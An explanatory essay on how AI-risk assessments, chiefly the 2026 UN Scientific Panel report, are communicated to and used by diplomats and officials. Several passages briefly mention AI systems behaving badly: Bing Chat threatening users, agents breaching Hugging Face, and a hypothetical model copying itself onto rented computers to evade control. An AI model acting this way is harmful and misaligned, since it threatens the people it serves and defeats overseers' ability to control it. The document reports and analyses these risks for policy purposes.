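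Scientists sometimes worry that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with five experiments and 5,780 participants. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. People read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, some with a statement of uncertainty and some without. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the figure could be higher or lower, while a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

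The results suggest that the AI assessments could give more ranges without losing many readers. But van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about facts and figures, such as the number of unemployed people. Readers may react differently to learning that two respected scientists each think the other is badly wrong. The participants were also members of the public, and a diplomat who has to defend a position the next morning may have less patience with ranges.

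### Is the agreed text a floor?

At the July launch of the UN report, Maria Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on" and explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. If the report does state only the minimum concern that members share, as she says, an official should assume that the typical member is more worried than the text suggests.

She also said that the members "build toward the center", which is different from settling on the least worried member's view. Suppose five members rate their concern about a risk from 0 to 10, and their ratings are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If everyone has to accept every sentence, the text can express a concern of no more than 2, which is lower than the other four ratings. If the group settles on the middle rating, the text expresses a concern of 5, with two members more worried than that and two less.

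The Panel's account fits the second case better. Under its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, and Bengio has said members sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. All 40 accepted the report as a whole, but a member can do that while thinking a few sentences go too far. So the report can't be the minimum everyone agrees on, at least not sentence by sentence.

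There is better evidence that some members wanted a stronger text. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes a joint message that Bengio and Ressa released with the report. They wrote that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination. Nothing in the report is as blunt. But the message shows the views of only two people, and members who found the report too alarming had no similar platform.

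Negotiation often removes alarming claims. In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists didn't understand them well enough to give a figure. The omission was defensible and the IPCC disclosed it, but a planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been mistaken. Predictions about future AI are vulnerable to the same kind of omission, since nobody can yet produce the evidence that a sceptical colleague would ask for.

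Reassuring claims can be just as hard to prove. "People would notice dangerous behaviour and stop it in time" is also a prediction about future systems, and a worried member could object to it on the same grounds. The UN report omits the Safety Report's February statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, and it does not mention that some experts find the worst scenarios implausible. The Panel may have rejected these points, found them out of date or run out of time. Whatever the reason, omitting the less worried side on this subject is hard to reconcile with the idea of a floor.

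Negotiation doesn't consistently make a text more or less alarming. It tends to remove any claim that a determined member can call unproven, and the result depends on who takes part and which side has to provide the proof. An official therefore can't correct for it by assuming that every sentence understates the risk.

### What a smoothed text can hide

Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel has smoothed over disagreement even though its mandate is to document disagreement, but they support this with a misquotation. They quote the Panel as saying that "no member endorses every point". The Panel wrote that no member is *expected* to endorse every point, which leaves open the possibility that many do.

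Their criticism is still partly right. The Panel does show disagreement about economic growth, where it gives several conflicting forecasts, and about whether deepfakes have affected elections. But it uses a footnote to report one of its most useful findings, that forecasters disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI.

The report is much less open about the pace of progress. It does not mention the researchers who think AI has reached a plateau, though Bengio acknowledged them at the launch. One chapter lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" among possible long-term developments, without dates or probabilities. The Panel drops the word "possible" in the takeaway at the top of that chapter and writes that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems".

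A Reuters story went further. The version printed in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), says the Panel "foresees" self-improving AI. This presents one of the most disputed questions in the field as a UN body's forecast, although the Panel's co-chair had declined to make that forecast on the same day. Two sentences on who expects what, and why, would have made this mistake less likely.

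### How one claim changed as people repeated it

The Panel's claim about methods for controlling AI changed even more. It appeared first in a chapter of the report, then in the executive summary and at the launch. It also reached the public through a United Nations (2026) press release, the Reuters story, and Shein (2026), *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, an article on the technology site eWeek.

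| Where | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter on governance | Reliable methods for retaining control "remain underdeveloped" | |
| Executive summary | Such methods "are lacking" | Immature methods became missing ones |
| Ressa at the launch | "Control is not guaranteed" | A claim about methods became one about results |
| Bengio in the press release | Science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm" | Loss of control became harm of any origin |
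| Business Standard | A UN panel warned that there are no such guarantees | Bengio's statement became the Panel's |
| Shein | The Panel reached a "startling conclusion" | A warning became a scientific finding |

The Panel's only source for the word "underdeveloped" is a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. A paper that old can't show what methods exist in 2026. The Panel could have cited newer work by Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in February that research on controlling misaligned AI "remains nascent".

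The change from "underdeveloped" to "lacking" could affect which policy an official favors. One who reads "underdeveloped" might want to fund more research, while one who reads "lacking" might want to stop companies from releasing autonomous systems. "Lacking" is arguably still accurate, since an underdeveloped method isn't a reliable one. Haste probably explains the change, as the summary has other slips. For example, it compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, where the chapter has 1940, and omits that the figure is for the United States.

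Many officials will see only the stronger version. The UN Panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Officials who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish can read the summary's phrase "are lacking", but not the chapter it is based on or the source cited there.

Ressa's "control is not guaranteed" sounds more alarming than the summary's "underdeveloped", but it is in one way a weaker claim. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge won't collapse, and people still drive across it because engineers have shown that the risk is tiny. A system that obeyed its users 99.99% of the time would also come without a guarantee.

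(The source for her words is a machine-made United Nations transcript, which is not an official record and has obvious errors, including "Joshua Ben-Joah" for Yoshua Bengio. A missing "not" would reverse her meaning. But she used the phrase twice in that speech, and she had also made the remark about floors and ceilings to the General Assembly in June, so these quotations are probably right. The transcript also closely matches the opening of Guterres's prepared remarks in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).)

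The biggest change came in the press release. Bengio's sentence covers harm that AI might cause "on its own or due to malicious users", so it is no longer only about control. It is also his own statement and does not appear in the report. The Panel's closest statement is a warning that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Several journalists presented Bengio's wording as a finding of all 40 scientists.

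The UN News article *‘The science is here’* uses the subheading "Better world or catastrophic harm?", which suggests that these are the only two possibilities, but it correctly attributes the warning about catastrophic harm to Bengio.

Shein's article has two further relevant errors. She quotes the report as warning that most countries depend on systems they can't "fully control", but the Panel wrote that they can't "fully adapt to local context", which is a complaint about languages and local needs. She also writes that the Panel may document scientific consensus "only". Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, so her readers wouldn't know to look for the disagreement.

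Coverage in other outlets was calmer. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) opened with governments' difficulty in regulating AI, and Media Rights Agenda led with the conditions for sharing its benefits. An official who sees a frightening headline about an expert report can check it fairly quickly by finding the sentence it is based on and noting who makes the claim, which verb the sentence uses and which source it cites.

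### What signed statements show

A signed statement avoids some of these problems because every signatory has endorsed the same words. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

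The sentence is short and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction might happen, so people could sign it for very different reasons. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and worries about engineered viruses could sign it, and so could one who puts it at 50% and worries about AI that escapes control. The signatures are good evidence that prominent scientists take extinction seriously, which some people had doubted, but they don't show how likely those scientists think it is.

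Later writers have stretched the statement a little. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that several hundred AI researchers signed it, but notes that it doesn't explicitly refer to loss of control. The report also cautions that expert opinion "cannot replace research". Less than a year later, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and several colleagues cited the statement and the 2023 survey of AI researchers to support the claim that "a large number of AI researchers" think loss of control could be severe enough to cause extinction. Many signatories probably do think so, but the statement they signed doesn't make that claim.

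"A large number" of signatures also doesn't show what share of the field agrees, because it leaves out how many researchers there are. Even 500 signatures would be only 2.5% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, and 0.5% of the 99,516 invited by the London team. Sceptics can't use these percentages to show that few researchers agree, because most of those invited to the surveys were probably never asked to sign.

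The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, organised a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including leading computer scientists, politicians and celebrities. The total is a sign of public concern, but most signatories aren't AI experts.

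The statement is also harder to interpret as a scientific opinion, because it combines a judgement about danger with a demand for a particular policy. An expert who expects disaster might refuse to sign because a ban looks unenforceable, while another who thinks disaster unlikely might sign as a precaution. The statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't specify who would decide whether it exists.

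Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together small groups of mostly Chinese and Western scientists, who then publish joint texts. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. These texts are useful to diplomats because they show what scientists from rival countries are willing to sign together, but they show much less about what the field as a whole thinks, since the organisers choose whom to invite. They also aren't independent of the Safety Report, because Bengio, who chairs it, and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who are among its senior advisers, have all helped convene the dialogues.

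*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out what its contributors agreed researchers should study, including how to measure whether an AI system could undermine human control and how often it would try. In the same passage, the contributors write that there is "currently a lack of expert consensus" on how likely loss of control is, and they quote the Safety Report's three groups of experts. A diplomat who cites the document by its title alone could easily give the impression that scientists have settled that question.

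## Why is it hard to brief diplomats and officials on AI?

Even with a clear and accurate summary, officials have to decide before the evidence is complete. Few officials have technical training, and much of what experts tell them goes out of date within months. The people who offer to explain AI to them often have a product or a cause to promote.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Short accounts of the evidence dilemma often give only one of its two sides. The UN Panel stresses the danger of waiting, since the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Bengio and colleagues also warn against acting too early, because a government can get stuck with measures that don't work.

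In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the American research organisation RAND describes the harm that hasty regulation can do. Safety rules can favour large companies over start-ups, because large companies can afford the lawyers. Restrictions on models that anyone can download may leave AI in fewer hands. Badly designed rules can also stop defenders from using AI against attackers, or discourage useful research. This harm rarely makes headlines, because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. If a government acts too late, both the damage and who is to blame may be obvious.

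That could make officials too cautious. But successful prevention is invisible too, so a minister who spends money to avert a disaster may get no credit for it.

Whether a government can safely wait for better evidence depends largely on whether it could undo the damage. Suppose it will take a year to find out whether a chatbot harms pupils' learning. If it does, schools can drop the chatbot and offer extra lessons, so the harm from waiting isn't permanent. Now suppose a company wants to publish a model that anyone can download, and it will take a year to find out whether the model helps people make weapons. The UN Panel points out that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is public. Waiting is much riskier in this case, even though the evidence is no weaker, because there may be copies all over the world by the time the answer is known.

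Ressa similarly said at the July launch of the UN report that governing under uncertainty is normal, but that mistakes with AI can't always be reversed, according to the United Nations transcript. Laws can also be hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and repealing it can take just as long.

### Can the dilemma justify any precaution?

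A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth the money if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 100. If the loss would be $100 trillion, the same precaution is worth the money if the chance is above 1 in 100,000.

Experts can't reliably estimate very small probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, changing the answer format lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. Anyone who can describe a bad enough outcome can therefore defend almost any precaution, which RAND raises as an objection to planning around the worst case. The same reasoning can also defend recklessness, since somebody could claim that AI will cure most diseases and that every month of delay will therefore lead to a vast number of deaths.

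In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on what companies may release. Downes, a commentator who doesn't really agree with them, quotes their three main arguments: such measures restrict people because of anticipated harms rather than harms that have occurred, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal policymaking process.

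The last argument seems the strongest, since governments can misuse emergency powers for any purpose. The first argument works well for harms that a government can repair, but a rule that requires a demonstrated harm can't prevent that harm from happening the first time.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can delay AI regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill. Casper and colleagues compare such arguments with those that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

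The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was disputing it. For many of the worst risks from AI, the evidence is missing. But Casper and colleagues are right that companies can prevent it from being gathered, because they decide what outsiders get to study.

### Choosing policies that work in several futures

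Bengio's answer to the dilemma is to choose policies that would work however the technology develops. Planning for a single future can fail badly. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026).

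The table gives a rough judgement of three policies a government could choose for the most capable AI models, in each of the three futures that Bengio and colleagues consider plausible by 2030.

| Policy | If progress stalls | If it continues at the recent pace | If AI speeds up its own development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the release of more capable models | High cost, little benefit | Prevents some harm, but blocks useful products | Could be very valuable, if enforceable |
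| Wait for proof of harm | Cheap | Rules keep arriving late | Possibly too late |
| Register large models and report serious incidents | Some wasted paperwork | Governments learn faster from failures | Early warning, but not enough by itself |

Someone sure that progress will stall should wait, while someone sure that AI will soon improve itself might prefer the ban. Registration and reporting are probably the best choice only in the middle column, but they also do some good if AI speeds up and impose little burden if progress stalls. That makes them attractive to a government that doesn't know how AI will progress.

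Casper and colleagues give another reason to start with reporting. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. For example, banning an ingredient limits what a food company can sell, while requiring a nutrition label only makes the company tell customers what the food contains. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it makes reporting more urgent because the reports supply the evidence.

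They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. That would understate the paperwork risk if the rules applied to small firms, so they defend thresholds based on a system's development cost or the computing power used to develop it. But developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make training-based thresholds less effective.

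Reporting rules can also have gaps. The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of some serious incidents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that events like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. The Institute also cites an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and a breach of an Australian government health portal as examples of the risk of underreporting.

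A policy can be useful in every scenario and still be far too weak for the worst one. Mengesha and colleagues rated the capabilities governments might need in a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest on most criteria. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system was decisive in 32%. These percentages only illustrate the problem, because the team covered just 13 of 65 capabilities in this small pilot and rated each at most twice.

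A government that chooses reporting must therefore also decide how it would respond to an alarming report. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out now who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether it could legally order a shutdown, even if they disagree about how likely the event is.

RAND is wary of tying automatic responses to particular AI milestones. AI has already passed several that would once have seemed remarkable, and none changed policy dramatically. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a looser approach, in which officials act on the best available evidence, state their doubts, monitor the results and revise.

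People with very different expectations about AI can support this sort of preparation. *Radical Optionality* argues for keeping governments' options open, and assumes a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of such rapid change, but their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also calls for reducing uncertainty and building resilience.

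### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

The UN report gives 88% as the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. By September, models had reached 94%, according to Todd's review of AI forecasts, which means the best model's error rate had halved from 12% to 6%. As recently as April, RAND had described leading models as well below expert level on this test.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, changed even faster. When the test came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, though people could solve all of it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the 100% result. An official still relying on a briefing from the spring would badly underestimate what the models can do, and one who heard only the 100% score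 would somewhat overestimate it.

Figures on AI use also go out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July, the UN Panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, though the two figures may not cover the same systems.

Reports are somewhat out of date when they appear. The UN report's figures end in May, which Ressa said at the launch "already feels like a while ago". A diplomat who uses the report to prepare for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will rely on figures at least a year old. Research on jobs is slower still. Bengio told reporters that such studies take one or two years, and AI keeps improving in the meantime.

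Some facts about AI go out of date more slowly than others. The countries that hold most of the world's computing power will probably still hold it next year, because data centres and chip factories take a long time to build. Statements about what AI can't do need the most care. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stated that general-purpose AI could not independently carry out programming or research projects lasting several days. A year later, the UN Panel expected agents to do programming tasks of that length soon if the trend continued. Briefers can't stop such statements from going out of date, but they can give the month of each measurement next to the number.

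### The people who have to use it

Most diplomats are generalists who change posts every few years and have to learn new subjects each time. A diplomat who started a three-year posting during the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 would have just handed over to somebody new. In a small country's mission to the UN, the person responsible for AI may also cover health, trade and human rights, and might have one afternoon to read a report that took specialists months to write.

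Diplomats often can't get much help from colleagues at home. The UN Panel writes that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff they need to understand and adapt to rapid technological change. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so a diplomat who asks the capital for instructions may find there is no policy to base them on.

The Panel also cites UN Trade and Development's count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that were not engaged in the main discussions about AI governance. That count predates the first Global Dialogue in July, which brought together all 193 member states. But attending a two-day meeting doesn't give a country the staff to prepare for it. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that just over 40 countries, about a fifth of the UN's members, had taken part in early consultations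 on the Dialogue. Governments asked for a predictable timetable and for ways to join from their capitals, which would help countries with few staff in New York or Geneva.

Officials may also want to hear about different topics from the ones experts want to discuss. The Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A ministry with nobody who can test a model or question a supplier can't do much with a warning about loss of control.

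### Jargon, translation and missing information

Some technical terms look simpler than they are. Many people call any AI model that they can download "open-source", but the UN Panel distinguishes between "open-weight" and "open-source" models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes only the finished model, while the developer of an open-source one also publishes some of what others would need to reproduce it, such as the training data. In both cases, the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse afterwards. A diplomat who agrees to promote open-source AI may not know which kind the other side has in mind. Participants at the UN Foundation's meeting complained that countries don't even have a shared definition of an ordinary word like "harm".

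Translation makes briefing harder. Spanish and Chinese each normally use one word (*seguridad* and *anquan*) for both "safety" and "security", so a sentence about preventing accidents can sound like one about hackers or national defence.

Simplifying a report can also change its meaning. *AI explained*, Dickinson's UN News guide to the UN report, says that policymakers need reliable data before they regulate, but that by the time they have enough, the technology may have moved on. This suggests that late rules will be out of date. The Panel gives a more serious warning, that officials may lose the chance to intervene at all. The guide's full title also says that the world "needs to act now", the sort of advice the Panel avoids giving.

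Even an official who understands every technical term depends on what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Some information may never be written down. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

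Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release. Mengesha and colleagues find that these thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. Under an executive order of June 2026, the American government can get access to certain new models up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees, and smaller countries have much less to offer developers in return for such access.

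Some of this secrecy is reasonable. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, experts suggested deciding separately what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. That would help officials whose governments have access to such an institution.

### Who explains AI to officials

Many officials know the expert assessments mainly from summaries. The UN report and the Safety Report each have a three-page executive summary. The Safety Report also has an extended summary for policymakers, plus lists of key points for people who need only one subject. AI now writes some of the material officials read. RAND had three language models draft most of its report on AI forecasts, while its researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

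Meetings let officials ask about what matters to their own countries. Bengio told journalists in July that when he and Ressa addressed the General Assembly on 19 June, delegates asked many questions about the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. He added there didn't seem to be a simple solution that a country could carry out alone.

On 5 February 2026, the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, held a private two-hour meeting in New York for ambassadors, UN officials, researchers, companies and campaigners. Participants said that policymakers need clear priorities more than exhaustive technical detail. They warned that a scientific panel could claim too little and leave governments paralysed by uncertainty, or claim too much and give them false certainty. To avoid both, they recommended explaining which assumptions lead experts to different conclusions.

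The UN Foundation's summary of the meeting states that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but gives no source, range or assumptions. The figure matches a projection that the consultancy PwC published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. A diplomat could easily repeat it in a speech as a current estimate.

In Geneva, the UN's training institute, UNITAR, and the non-profit DiploFoundation teach diplomats about digital subjects, including AI. These courses can cover the basics well, but the diplomats who take them soon move to other posts. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute also put their case to governments. Officials can allow for the bias of a group that openly wants a ban on superintelligence, but may find it harder to judge which of its technical claims other experts would accept.

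Company executives have the best access to political leaders. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the leaders had a working lunch with technology executives to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. France had invited people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Mistral AI and several start-ups. The summit ended two weeks before the UN Panel published its report, so the leaders heard from the companies first. In July, the AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting. Its members include several heads of state alongside executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

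Governments would be foolish to exclude executives, who know things about their models that nobody else does. But these executives are also discussing rules for their own companies, and a president at a lunch can't easily check what they say. An independent scientist at the same table would help.

It is hard to tell how well any of these formats works. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Several participants thought the Global Dialogue had gone fairly well, while others found it abstract. The UN Foundation reports what people said at its own meeting. Neither account measures whether officials understood AI better afterwards. An organiser could find out by offering a course to a random selection of missions and asking all the missions, including those not selected,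 the same questions six months later, much as researchers have tested AI tutors in schools.

### Experiments with officials

Economists have run experiments on how officials respond to research, though not to research about AI. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023), a study conducted with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, compared policymakers with researchers and with practitioners, such as the staff of international organisations. Participants estimated the effects of development programmes and then saw the results of real evaluations.

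Before seeing any results, the policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than the other groups did. They were also more certain, although they said they were less familiar with the programmes. Participants then changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad news.

They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, which show how precise an estimate is. Suppose one study finds that a programme raised school attendance by 5 percentage points, with an interval from 4 to 6. Another finds the same 5 points, but with an interval from −5 to 15, so the programme may even have done harm. The second study is less precise, so it should change people's minds much less. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt describes giving too little weight to such differences as a bias.

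Ignoring the range around an estimate probably matters for some claims about AI. In the trial of Google's tutor in Sierra Leone, for instance, the true gain could have been close to zero or almost twice the estimate. An education minister who ignored that range would be far too confident about buying the tutor. But for the biggest questions about AI, nobody has an estimate good enough to put a proper range around.

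It is less clear whether the preference for good news carries over to AI. If it does, officials will accept promising results about AI more readily than warnings. But the participants in the experiment worked in or around development, and many presumably wanted the programmes to succeed. By contrast, an official who distrusts AI companies may welcome a warning.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In one, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn what studies had found, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the results. They valued larger studies more, which suggests that officials do care about precision, at least when it is given as a number of people rather than an interval. In the other, mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters make people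 more likely to pay their taxes, and their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

The Brazilian results are encouraging because they show that a briefing can change what governments do. But a reminder letter is cheap and well tested, and a mayor can simply decide to send one. A diplomat who finds a briefing on AI convincing still has to persuade a ministry at home and then other countries, and no trials show which policy would prevent a loss of control. The results are a better guide to smaller decisions, such as whether a city should use AI to screen patients for eye disease.

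On average, the Brazilian officials did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. Most research on AI's effects comes from rich countries, so officials elsewhere who don't make this distinction could assume that findings about American or Danish workers apply to workers in their own countries.

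## Should scientists recommend policy, and have governments used their reports?

At the July launch of the UN report, reporters repeatedly asked what governments should do about AI, and Bengio and Ressa declined to say. When an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the Panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role, according to the United Nations transcript. The Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Safety Report follows a similar rule and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes.

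The rule separates findings about what is true from recommendations about what to do. For example, scientists can report the finding that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is public, but a recommendation that governments ban such models doesn't follow from that finding alone. It also depends on how much useful research, or independence from foreign companies, is worth giving up for a ban, and scientists have no special authority on that question.

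### The case for staying neutral

Bengio told reporters that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. For example, the American government's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. If the Panel had called for compulsory licences for frontier models, the government would have had a motive to dispute its findings on cyberattacks, even though the findings would be the same.

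Ressa said that the report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it doesn't prescribe policy. Her claim about Beijing has some support. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the report for presenting AI neither simply as a threat nor with one-sided optimism, and for placing the global South at the centre of governance. They aren't the Chinese government, but their review suggests that the text is at least acceptable in China. The United States, however, opposed the Panel before the Panel had written anything, so careful wording could hardly have prevented the objection.

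### The case for saying more

A reporter from the news agency AFP argued the opposite to the co-chairs. She said that thirty years ago the IPCC also concentrated on describing and explaining the science, "and it didn't work". Many climate scientists have since told governments what to do.

Her example shows that good evidence isn't enough, but it doesn't show that recommendations would have worked better. Other sources have given governments plenty of advice to cut emissions. Cost and powerful interests probably explain more of the delay than the IPCC's reluctance to recommend policy.

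Bengio answered that scientists can still campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa both do. It is hard for one person to keep the roles of campaigner and Panel member apart. Ressa interrupted one of her own answers to say she was speaking "not as a panel chair". When a Reuters reporter suggested that poorer countries would need a broader initiative, Bengio replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

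Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* is much harsher. The human rights group writes that the report "reeks of neutrality" and asks why something so well cited is "so toothless". It complains that the Panel documents the concentration of computing power and wealth but treats it as a gap between countries that training and investment could narrow. The foundation sees the real divide as between the few people who own the technology and everyone else.

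The Panel could have answered part of this criticism without breaking the rule, because reporting who owns the leading companies is not a recommendation. It compared countries instead of owners, and that choice affects what readers notice. But the foundation also wants to remove the profit incentive from products that exploit loneliness, which is a political programme. It argues that the world has enough evidence but lacks political will. If so, governments would probably ignore recommendations from the Panel too.

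An earlier group of experts, the advisory body Guterres had set up, did make recommendations. It wanted a scientific panel, a yearly meeting on AI governance and a global fund with $10 billion to start (Lynch, 2024, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*). Governments have since created a panel and a dialogue, but a draft of the Global Digital Compact cut the fund's initial target to $100 million, and the fund was still only a proposal in July 2026. Governments accepted the cheaper recommendations, though some of them may have wanted the panel and the dialogue anyway.

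The Panel could also compare policies by their results without recommending one. It could report, for example, whether compulsory incident reporting had helped regulators find failures sooner, and what it had cost companies. Governments would still decide whether the benefit was worth the cost. The Panel writes that dozens of governance instruments already exist but people rarely measure how well they work. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel plans a thematic brief on that subject, which could be more useful to officials than another list of risks.

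### Does the UN report keep its own rule?

Mostly, but several passages in the UN Panel's report are recommendations or come close.

| Passage | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | A recommendation |
| Governance "should not only target content moderation" | A recommendation |
| Agentic AI "demands action" | A call to act, followed by suggestions |
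| The proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" | A mild endorsement |
| Banning generative AI for all minors "would conflict with" useful applications | A finding with an obvious policy implication |

Ressa went further at the launch, saying that "the most urgent governance shift" was from content moderation to system architecture. She called this the report's strongest directional claim. She meant that governments should regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people instead of policing individual posts.

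This may be good advice, but it is a policy recommendation, because calling one change the most urgent ranks it above everything else a government could do. The Panel could have reported only the evidence that further training makes models considerably more persuasive, and noted that removing individual posts does nothing about this. Most readers would have reached the same conclusion by themselves.

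Few governments object to safer systems, so these lapses are unlikely to start a dispute. But they make it harder for the Panel to argue that it leaves all policy to others, especially if a government already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI.

The rule doesn't bind UN officials, who drew their own conclusions immediately. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In the UN's guide to the report, Dickinson writes that the report "finds" that stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards "are needed". So most people will hear the Panel's evidence and the UN's advice together.

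### How governments voted on the Panel

When the General Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, so about 61% of all members voted in favour. Delegations miss votes for many reasons, so not voting doesn't necessarily mean a state objected.

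United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records what governments said at the meeting.

| Government or group | Vote | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The Panel goes beyond the UN's mandate and competence |
| Paraguay | Against | No reason recorded |
| Ukraine | Abstained | Supports the Panel but objects to its Russian member |
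| Tunisia | Abstained | No reason recorded |
| China | For | Capacity-building should be a "core issue" |
| Group of 77 and China (developing countries) | Members vote separately | Developing countries need a fair part in AI governance |
| European Union | Members vote separately | Panel members must protect its independence and scientific quality |
| United Kingdom | For | The Panel should publish its working procedures |

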